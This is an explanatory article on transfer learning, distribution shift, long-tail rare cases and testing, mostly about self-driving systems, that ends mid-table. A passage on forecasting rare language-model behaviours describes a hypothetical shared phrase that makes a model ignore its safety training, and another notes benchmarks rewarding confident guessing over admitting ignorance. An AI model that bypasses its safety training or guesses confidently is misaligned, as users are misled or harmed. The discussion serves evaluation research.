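# Transfer learning and rare cases: why narrowly trained AI systems fail in novel situations

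## What transfer, distribution shift and the long tail mean

Transfer learning is the use of what a machine-learning model has learned on one task or dataset to do better on another. Developers can start from a network that recognises cars in photographs, for instance, when they build one to recognise trucks. How much carries over depends on what the old and new data have in common. This also applies when the task stays the same but the setting changes, as when a hospital installs a diagnostic model trained on patients from elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. Many failures come from the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a system encounters. A model can score extremely well on familiar cases and still fail on these.

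### Training as the minimising of an average

Consider a driving system whose developers recorded human drivers in a few sunny cities. Each training example pairs an input (the camera images at one moment, plus the car's speed) with a desired output, here the path the human driver took over the next few seconds. The model is a function f with millions of adjustable numbers, and it turns the input into a proposed path. A separate formula, the loss ℓ, measures how bad the proposal is compared with the recorded path. Training adjusts the numbers, a small batch of examples at a time, to bring down the average loss over all n examples:

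(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

In the standard terms given by the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the average above is the empirical risk, and the risk is the expected loss over the whole population of cases from which the examples came. Nobody has the whole population, so developers minimise the empirical risk and hope that it approximates the risk well.

That hope depends on future cases coming from the training distribution, which is the mix of situations, with their frequencies, from which the developers drew their examples. The textbook treats this as the default assumption for a model that is trained once and then shipped, such as the cat detector in a cat flap that never gets an update. Minimising average loss can work well when the assumption holds, but according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), it "may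 fail severely" when the assumption does not hold. Cases from a different mix, including kinds of case absent from the training data, are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training.

No training method is robust to every possible change. *Dive into Deep Learning* proves this with an example in which, from tomorrow, everything we now call a cat counts as a dog and vice versa, while the photographs stay the same. No model could detect the switch from the photographs alone. Training and use must still resemble each other in some way, so it matters which part of the resemblance has been lost.

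### Three departures from the training data

The mildest departure is a change in proportions. For example, the sunny-city recordings contain a little rain, and the company then launches in a city where it rains every other day. Every situation is familiar, but some are now more common. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets built to study such problems, calls this subpopulation shift. Its effect depends on how good the model already is at the cases that become more common. One WILDS model, which classified land use from satellite images, reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. If the share of African images rose, its average accuracy would fall even though the model was unchanged. The shift can also cause no loss of accuracy. In a test on driving photographs, where the model only had to report which of nine kinds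 of object were present, a model trained on day and night images in roughly equal parts reached 87.1% accuracy on a similar mix and 89.7% on non-daytime images alone.

A situation can also be new because it combines familiar elements in a new way. Say the recordings include roadworks by day and ordinary streets by night, but no roadworks by night. The model then has to handle cones in darkness after training on cones and darkness only separately. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses the term compositional shift for cases where some combinations of attributes are completely absent from training but present in the test.

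Some elements appear nowhere in the training data. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of e-scooters, which could not have appeared in any recording made before they arrived on the streets. A new element can also be a condition that alters the whole image. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) notes that Cityscapes, a set of street images, contains neither aeroplanes nor bad weather. Fog and an aeroplane on the road would be equally new to a model trained only on Cityscapes, although the aeroplane would fill one part of the image and the fog would affect all of it.

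Statisticians call it covariate shift when only the inputs change, and concept shift when the right answer to a given input changes. Driving from day into night is covariate shift, since a red light still means stop. Moving a driving system from Boston to Singapore adds some concept shift, because traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so two empty streets may look much alike but call for opposite lanes.

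### Rare cases, novel cases and "edge cases"

A rare case has a small but positive probability under the training distribution, while a novel case has zero probability. Night driving is rare in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. Because 88% of its scenes are in daytime, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night scenes as long-tail data, though a system can still learn from about one scene in eight. The e-scooter was novel to any system trained before its launch, and more recordings from that period would not have helped.

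A standard repair for distribution shift makes the difference concrete. If developers know how common each kind of case will be in use, they can multiply its loss during training by the ratio

(probability in use) ÷ (probability in training)

Suppose rain makes up 1% of the recordings and 10% of the driving in the new city. Each rainy example then counts ten times, and the average again matches driving in the new city. E-scooters had zero probability in training, so the formula would require dividing by zero, and there is no example to reweight. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the method works only if every case met in use had some chance of appearing in training.

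Distribution shift and the long tail can be hard to tell apart in practice. Koh and colleagues concede that a test domain may be present in the training set at a very low frequency. A training set is also only a sample, so it may contain no examples of a kind of case that lies inside the training distribution. A kind of case that occurs once in a million scenes has about a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of a million.

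This partly explains why practitioners call both sorts "edge cases". Rahmani and colleagues define an edge case as "a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention", where rare means frequent enough across a full-scale fleet to be a problem. This engineering definition picks out situations that need special work, so it hardly matters whether the training data held three examples or none. The survey also reports a proposal to reserve "edge case" for one condition at an extreme, such as very low visibility, and "corner case" for several ordinary conditions that coincide, such as moderate rain on a bend in dense traffic just as the car ahead brakes. Few people seem to observe the distinction; *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), an earlier literature review, also found the terms used as synonyms.

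Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an observation with near-zero probability under the training set that the developers collected. A corner case therefore stops being one as soon as developers train on examples of it, and the same scene can be a corner case for one system and routine for another. For example, an older classification they mention lists traffic jams as an anomaly, but existing automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

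Rarity is also different from difficulty. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on predicting the movements of road users, points out that a scenario may be statistically rare but trivial to predict, or very common but extremely hazardous. For example, a parade float moving slowly along an empty road is unusual, but a car can handle it by keeping its distance.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and narrow competence

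Most transfer learning today happens in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a model on broad data, such as a large share of the text and images on the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set for a particular task. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system named EMMA that uses Google's general-purpose Gemini model to plan a path, detect objects and understand the road. Pretraining is attractive to the sunny-city company because the web has many pictures of snow, which its own recordings may lack.

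Pretraining can therefore turn some novel cases into rare ones. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how models learn representations, goes further and argues that for broadly pretrained models it is enough to study shifts in proportion, partly because developers commonly fine-tune on the new distribution. But a self-driving car can't have been fine-tuned for e-scooters on the day the first one appears, because nobody has recorded the data yet.

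Narrow competence means high performance over a limited range of cases. It isn't necessarily a defect, since a company can confine its self-driving cars to an operating domain (the places, weather and other conditions in which the system may run) that matches what they do well. It becomes dangerous when people mistake it for general competence, which is easy to do from ordinary test scores.

Testing a system in a new city is a simple way to look for the limits of transfer. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner trained only on Boston data. In Boston, its planned path deviated from the recorded one by an average of 0.61 m, and its collision rate was 0.01%. In three districts of Singapore, the average deviation was between 1.06 and 1.32 m, and the collision rate was between 0.10% and 0.51%. By contrast, when Koh and colleagues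 trained their nine-object recogniser on New York images and tested it in California, accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.9%. Recognising a bus in a picture is much easier than steering around it, and New York and California drive on the same side of the road, while Boston and Singapore don't. Knowing that the distribution has shifted is therefore not enough to predict how large the drop will be.

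Driving models can also do worse on new streets within the cities they were trained in. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard driving benchmark, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They divided the data again so that training and test areas did not overlap, retrained three camera-based models, and compared the old and new versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The new versions, which had not trained in those areas, scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. A baseline with no cameras, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so part of the drop probably comes from the different training sets. But for the worst-affected model, the gap was 6.9 points where the old version's training drives had passed and 0.7 where they had not, which suggests that the old version had memorised places.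 Such memory is a shortcut, a rule that predicts the right answer on the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, dispute that models rely on remembered locations. According to Poh and colleagues, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from one planner's training data and found no drop in performance on a version of the benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues did the same with two other planners on ordinary recorded scenes, scores fell by about 11 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one in the other cities. Their evidence seems stronger for recorded scenes, which make up the original benchmark, but they did not test re-rendered ones.

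In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens and colleagues removed a trained planner's view of the current scene and fine-tuned it to work from memories stored on earlier drives past the same spot. Although it couldn't see the traffic in front of it, the planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with working cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The method worked much less well on two other benchmarks with more demanding interactions.

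### An average that hides the tail

Suppose now that the sunny-city system meets two sorts of case. In ordinary ones, 99.9% of the total, it makes an error 0.1% of the time. In the remaining 0.1% it fails half the time. Over a million cases:

| Kind of case | Number of cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.15% | 1,499 |

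Overall accuracy is 99.85%, and the rare cases, one in a thousand, account for a third of all errors. If the system failed on every rare case, overall accuracy would be 99.80%. If it handled rare cases as well as ordinary ones, accuracy would be 99.90%, only a tenth of a percentage point higher.

In the same example, halving the error rate on ordinary cases through further training would remove about 500 errors, as many as eliminating every failure in the tail. Both improvements would lower the average error rate by the same amount, even if the ordinary errors are slightly clumsy lane changes and the rare ones are crashes. If an error in a rare case does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the tail accounts for 83% of the harm. And if the system moves to a city where rare cases make up 1% of the total, its overall error rate roughly quadruples, to 0.6%.

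One in a thousand is a plausible figure. Xu and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company, report searching 6,391,012 miles of its driving logs for long-tail situations such as debris on the road, awkward construction zones and unusual vehicles. The automatic criteria matched 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and about 0.03% remained after people checked the results. These shares of miles depend on one company's criteria and don't include error rates, so the 50% in the table remains an assumption.

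The comparison of old and new streets shows how an average can hide complete failures. On streets with no training drives, the share of scenes in which the worst-affected planner scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its mean score on all other scenes fell from 92.5 to 91.1. The extra zeros account for about four fifths of the six-point drop in its overall score. One scene in ten is not very rare, and Poh and colleagues sorted the scenes by outcome, not by how unusual they were. Still, a reader who saw only the overall score would think the planner had become slightly worse at driving and miss that it was about twice as likely to fail completely.

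## How rare cases add up and how much testing reveals them

If ten thousand kinds of case each occur once in a million scenes, together they make up 1% of all scenes. A developer who records a million random scenes has a 37% chance of missing any given kind, so the recordings will probably lack about 3,700 of them. About one future scene in 270 will then belong to one of the missing kinds. In practice nobody has a list of all the kinds, so the developer has to estimate how common the missing ones are from the recordings alone.

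### Estimating the chance of something new

The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It puts the chance that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen at

(kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (observations)

If the developer sorts 10,000 scenes into kinds and finds 400 kinds with exactly one scene each, the estimated chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. If the developer removes any one scene, the other 9,999 will include another of its kind unless it is one of the 400 singletons. So 4% of the scenes would have been the first of their kind if they had arrived last, and the next scene to arrive is in almost the same position.

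Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen kinds the missing mass. An estimate of it from a small collection can be off by a fair amount. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound under which the missing mass exceeds the estimate by at most √(3 ln(3/δ) ÷ n), where n is the number of observations and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 10,000 scenes and a 5% risk, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so if the estimate is 4%, the true figure could be as high as 7.5%. With a million scenes, the margin would be 0.35 points.

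The method assumes that observations are independent and come from a mix that stays the same. Driving logs can easily violate independence. If a car films one overturned lorry for forty frames, counting frames makes overturned lorries look like a familiar kind, although the car met only one. Counting encounters instead removes most of that error. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts cases into kinds. Finer sorting, such as separating "cyclist carrying a ladder" from "cyclist", produces more singletons and a larger estimate. The 4% is therefore useful only if the sorting follows differences that matter for driving.

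The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds are missing. A missing mass of 4% could consist of 400 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 scenes, or of 40,000 kinds that each occur once in a million. Another 50,000 scenes would cover nearly all of the 400 but only about one in twenty of the 40,000.

### How slowly more data closes the gap

Many collections have a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. A simple model of this is a power law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^(−a). If there are infinitely many kinds, a must be above 1 for the frequencies to add up to a finite total. The tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first when a = 2 and about a thirtieth as common when a = 1.5, so a smaller exponent puts more of the total in the tail.

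After n observations, the developer has probably seen the kinds whose frequency is well above 1/n and missed those whose frequency is well below it. Leaving out constants, the boundary between them lies at the rank r where

r^(−a) ≈ 1/n, so r ≈ n^(1/a)

The unseen share is roughly the sum of all frequencies beyond rank r. An integral of x^(−a) from r upwards approximates that sum and is proportional to r^(−(a−1)). Putting in the value of r gives

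unseen share ∝ n^(−(a−1)/a)

| Exponent a | Unseen share shrinks as | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | about 32 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 100 billion times as much |

A developer with 10,000 scenes who wants to cut the unseen share from 4% to 0.4% would need a million scenes at a = 2 and ten million at a = 1.5. If there were instead a fixed number of equally common kinds, the unseen share would fall exponentially. With 100 such kinds, a thousand observations would leave less than 0.01% unseen.

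Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) uses this calculation to model how a learner's error falls with more data. The learner stores the right answer for every kind it has seen, repeats it when the kind returns, and fails on anything new, so its expected error is the missing mass. Hutter wanted to explain why the error of large neural networks falls as a power of the amount of data, and more slowly than the 1/√n or 1/n he derived for models with a fixed number of parameters. Even this trivial learner produces such slow curves when the data follow a power law.

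He also tried the learner on English text. Word frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, which puts a close to 1, and more than half of the words in his sample appeared only once. A power law fitted the error curve reasonably well, though the error fell faster for large n because a finite text has a finite vocabulary. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning because his learner, unlike a neural network, doesn't generalise from one input to similar ones.

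A model can generalise to kinds of example it has never seen when they share parts with kinds it has. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) restates Hutter's formula and contrasts it with the case of artificial data in which hidden rules build each example out of smaller pieces, level by level. Once a network has enough of this data to detect the rules, it can handle new examples built from them. Its error stays high at first and then drops steeply, and experiments with deep image networks confirmed how much data the drop requires. The missing mass is therefore the error of a model that only memorises, whereas a real model can get some unseen kinds right and some familiar ones wrong.

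### Koopman's heavy tail of surprises

Koopman (2018) applied the same reasoning to road testing in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. He imagined a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers would see every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the overall rate is the same and testers would again record about a thousand surprises, but these would cover only 1% of the kinds. Fixing that 1% would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

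A company could tell the two situations apart by applying the Good-Turing estimate to its own logs. With 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any would appear exactly once, but with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand surprises would be the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would then be 99%. A falling rate of surprises on familiar test routes would not give this information.

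Koopman's example assumes that fixing one kind of rare case does nothing for the others. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post that accompanied his position paper, acknowledges that engineers can generalise from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations, and that this will help. It claims that a heavy tail could defeat a plain cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The idea that real roads have such a tail was a conjecture, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

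Koopman sounds more certain in a recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He compares severe crashes to lottery prizes. A million Powerball tickets would probably include one $50,000 prize and no prize of $1 million or more, although the biggest prizes are the reason people play. He adds that a company only needs to catch enough edge cases that people will accept the remaining risk, and he thinks robotaxis have not reached that point.

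### When one example is all there is

Good-Turing also estimates how often future cases will be of kinds that the developer has seen only once. Removing a scene from the collection, as before, leaves exactly one other of its kind only if that kind had two scenes. If the 10,000 scenes include 100 such kinds, they account for 200 scenes, so the kinds seen once should make up about 2% of future cases.

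Two percent is a lot for a system that is otherwise 99% accurate, and it depends entirely on how the model handles single examples. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) argues that a model may need to memorise such examples to get rare cases right. Machine-learning textbooks usually treat memorising as a fault, because a model that fits every quirk of its training data may do worse on new data. Feldman considered data made up of many subpopulations, some common and some rare, where one subpopulation reveals little about the right answer for another. If the training set contains only one example of a subpopulation, that example is the only evidence about the rest of it. A model that treats the example as noise and doesn't fit it will get later members of the subpopulation wrong too.

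He showed that the extra error, compared with the best possible learner, is at least about

(singletons the model fails to fit) × (average frequency of a kind seen once)

In the developer's collection, the kinds seen once have an average frequency of 2% ÷ 400, or one in 20,000. A model that fails to fit 100 of these 400 kinds therefore loses about half a percentage point of accuracy.

The argument fails if singletons almost never recur. Some are freak events or labelling mistakes, and memorising those doesn't help. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, only about five kinds would turn up twice in a billion miles, and learning perfectly from every singleton would prevent only 1% of future surprises. A learner cannot tell from one example whether it represents a small subpopulation or nothing, so it has to memorise both kinds to get the benefit.

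Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They defined the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training with it, minus the probability that a model does so after training without it. If those probabilities are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. Measuring this directly would mean retraining once for every image, so they trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given image with those that weren't.

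Removing strongly memorised images from the training set lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of images at random. Feldman and Zhang also looked for test images that the model classified correctly because of heavy reliance on a single training image. The two images were often very similar, such as the same unusual object from a similar angle. This supports the theory's mechanism fairly directly. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment shows that memorising helps with rare cases that recur. It did not test kinds of cases that were missing from the training set.

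### Rare facts in language models

Facts in text also have a long tail, with some, such as the capital of France, appearing on millions of web pages and others, such as a village doctor's birthday, on perhaps one. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how this affects language models' accuracy on trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on questions with around ten thousand. To check that frequency was the cause, they deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model, which did worse on those questions.

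Later work has found the same pattern as in BLOOM, which is now an old model. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that scaling has mostly improved models' knowledge of common facts, and that models retain rare ones less reliably. In one medical study it cites, open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in patient cases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs.

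Badhe and colleagues describe several ways a model can lose a rare fact. A fact's average effect on the model's parameters during training is proportional to its frequency, so a rare fact produces only a few scattered updates, which updates from common material can overwrite. The model can also lower its average loss by learning a generic answer, such as the usual occupation of people from a given time and place, instead of the specific one. Even a fact that survives training may not reach the user, because many systems discard low-probability words when they generate text, and the right word for an obscure fact is often among them. Greater size helps with some of these problems, and they cite work in which larger models used their extra capacity to store more individual facts.

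Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala connected singletons to hallucination, the confident production of false statements, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their argument starts with the Good-Turing estimate. If 20% of the statements in a training text are facts that appear once, then about 20% of the probability in the world's stock of true statements belongs to facts the text never mentions. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match, on average, how often statements of that sort occur. Such a model must give about 20% of its own probability to unseen statements. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and far more are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. As Uzunoglu and colleagues restate the result,

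hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − calibration error − small terms

If the singleton rate were 20% and the calibration error were 5 points, at least about 15% of the model's statements would be false, ignoring the small terms.

The proof assumes that each document holds one statement, that the training text contains no falsehoods, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The last condition restricts the result to arbitrary facts, such as the publication of *The Shining* in 1977, that nobody can work out from other knowledge. The result does not cover skills such as comparing decimal numbers, which a model can learn to apply to pairs it has never seen.

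Kalai, Nachum and colleagues applied the idea to questions and answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a fifth of people's birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a model that has just finished pretraining to give wrong answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but they argue that common benchmarks discourage this, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer and a guess is sometimes right.

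Singletons can still be useful in training data, despite the bound. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models on materials-science and genomics data, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. They then had the models propose chemical formulas with given properties, or edits to DNA sequences, and counted exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on more singletons found more of the true answers in both fields and across two model families. The benefit weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less well calibrated.

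Their explanation is that a model trained on many singletons gives more probability to unseen statements, and in a field with regularities, some of those statements are plausible and turn out to be true. If half of the plausible statements are true, the model will on average produce one discovery for every hallucination among them. Kalai and Vempala's condition that all unseen statements are equally likely would have ruled out almost any discovery. The singleton rate therefore measures how much lies beyond the training text, and a model's success with that material depends on how regular the subject is.

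### What a test without failures can establish

Testing faces the tail from the other side. A system may run through n trials without a failure, and its developer wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

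since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read of operations with no recorded complications, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. At exactly 30 it gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact calculation gives 9.5%.

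Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, did the calculation for self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, its operator would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

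A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) calculated that one fatal crash during the test would raise the required total to 403 million miles, and a second would raise it to 535 million. Their figures imply a slightly more lenient benchmark of one death per 85 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes even more driving, because an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, whatever the rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, at the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even longer, since deaths would be rarer. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock's report appeared. Waymo, their successor, now publishes crash comparisons over a far greater distance.

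All these figures assume that the failure rate stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. If an update introduces a new fault, 274 million miles without a death on the old version are little evidence that the new one is safe. Discarding all earlier mileage after every small update would be excessive, but an operator who keeps it is assuming that the update did not make behaviour in dangerous situations worse. Counting a more common event than deaths, such as minor crashes, also requires an assumption. Koopman and colleagues note that the developer has to show that minor crashes by automated cars lead to deaths in the same proportion as those by human drivers.

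The rule of three also applies only to a type of event that the tester chose in advance. If a million independent scenes contain no runaway pram, the tester can conclude that prams run away in fewer than about three scenes per million. Ten thousand other kinds of event can each stay below that limit and still make up 1% of scenes together, as in the example at the start.

### Making rare situations common in a test

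Simulation lets testers meet dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. To recover the real failure rate, they use importance sampling, which gives each failure the weight

(frequency of the situation on the road) ÷ (frequency in the test)

This is the reweighting formula that developers use for distribution shift, applied here to tests instead of training examples.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once in 100,000 encounters, and the system crashes in 1% of such cases. Ordinary driving would produce one crash of this type per 10 million encounters. A simulator can include a close cut-in in every tenth encounter. A thousand simulated encounters then contain about 100 cut-ins and one crash. The crash receives a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or one ten-thousandth, so the estimated rate is one ten-thousandth of a crash per thousand encounters, or again one in 10 million.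 To collect 100 crashes for a more reliable estimate, testers need 100,000 simulated encounters instead of a billion ordinary ones.

Choosing what to make common is the difficult part, because a dangerous event usually depends on several cars doing particular things over many seconds. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach simulated surrounding cars when to make a risky manoeuvre and which one to make. They trained only on critical moments, because the uneventful moments that make up most of traffic would have swamped the training signal. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while its software received the simulated traffic as if it were there. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than tests in ordinary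 simulated traffic.

The weights are accurate only if the road frequencies used to calculate them are accurate. If close cut-ins are actually ten times as common as the traffic data suggest, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low. As with reweighted training data, weights cannot make up for a kind of case that is missing altogether, such as e-scooters. A more awkward problem arises when the simulator includes a dangerous situation but rarely generates it. Most test runs will miss it and produce a crash rate that is too low, while an occasional run will include it and produce a huge weight. Several runs can therefore agree with one another and all be wrong.

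*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes finding failures from estimating how often they happen. A program that searches for crashes can be very useful to engineers even if it gives no failure rate, because they can fix what it finds. A regulator who wants to know the risk per mile also needs weights that correct for how much more often dangerous situations come up in the search than on the road.

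### Collections of rare cases

Testers can also collect recordings of rare situations and test systems on them. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 driving segments, including 1,505 in the test set. Xu and colleagues describe the dataset's segments as situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. That figure is the combined share of everything that the search of Waymo's logs and the human reviewers kept. Each particular kind of situation is rarer, but they don't report how rare.

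The researchers searched the logs using rules, such as one for cyclists losing control nearby and another for people in uniform directing traffic. The rules used labels that Waymo's software had already assigned to objects and movements. The researchers also used Gemini to search for particular unusual objects.

Human raters chose three possible paths for each of these segments and scored each path from 0 to 10. A planner that closely follows one of these paths gets that path's score, and a lower score the further it strays. This method catches mistakes that the usual measure, average distance from the recorded path, can miss. One entry to Waymo's public contest had one of the lowest average distances but a lower rater score than most competitors.

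However, the score has a floor of 4, which a planner receives even if it turns right where all three rated paths turn left. A planner that scored 8.4 on nine tenths of the segments and failed completely on the rest, scoring 4, would average 7.96, almost the same as one that scored 8 on every segment. The contest entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail range from 7.54 to 7.99, so the averages alone don't show whether the best planner fails less often or just drives a little better in the segments that every planner can handle.

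A collection like this can measure the tail of rare situations only if the search behind it could find the ones that matter. The rules can match only what someone thought of and what the labelling software recognised. If the software missed an object, there is no label to search for, and a planner may miss the same kind of object. The mix of segments also depends on the rules and the reviewers' choices, so if a planner fails on 10% of the segments, its failure rate on rare situations in traffic could be higher or lower, depending on how often each kind occurs.

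### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A language model may answer thousands of test queries safely and then misbehave once it has handled a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Because these models choose their words partly at random, each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it ten times. But the tester can often calculate this probability from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word of a harmful answer, without waiting for the behaviour to occur.

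The forecast uses the highest of these probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out values near zero. They plot the scores of the riskiest queries against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. These points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one query in a million should exceed, even if the test included only a few thousand. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of yearly maxima. The forecasts held up for query volumes up to 1,000 times larger than the test.

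The fitted line stays accurate only if the riskiest queries in use come from the same population as those in the test. If users discovered an odd phrase that made the model ignore its safety training and shared it online, queries containing it might produce the bad behaviour half the time. The fitted line would not reflect this risk if no test query contained the phrase. The method can therefore forecast how far a known pattern of risk extends, but it cannot predict the effect of a new way of asking.

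## Why training can select a rule that fails on unusual cases

When a model is given a kind of case missing from its training data, it applies a rule it learned from other cases. Several rules usually fit the training data, and they can give the same answers on every familiar case but different answers on an unusual one.

### Several rules for the same examples

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with simple pictures that each contain a star or a moon. In the training pictures, stars appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. A model could therefore get every picture right by recognising the shape, counting white pixels or checking the position. Testing the model on new pictures with the same pattern can't reveal which rule it uses. The network they trained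 learned position, and it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts like this one from overfitted rules. An overfitted rule fails on new data from the same mix, so an ordinary test exposes it, while a shortcut fails only on OOD data. The pictures alone don't determine whether shape or position is the right rule, but people prefer shape because they know what stars and moons are.

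Animals learn shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats used the smell of the paint on a maze's walls to tell the walls apart, which made it seem that they could distinguish subtle colours despite their poor colour vision.

### Waterbirds on land

Photographs contain many similar coincidences. Cows, for example, usually appear on grass. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study a coincidence of known strength. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

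They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to tell the two types of bird apart and measured its accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. They did the same for two other datasets with known coincidences, using a language model for the text dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Incidental cue | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
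| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

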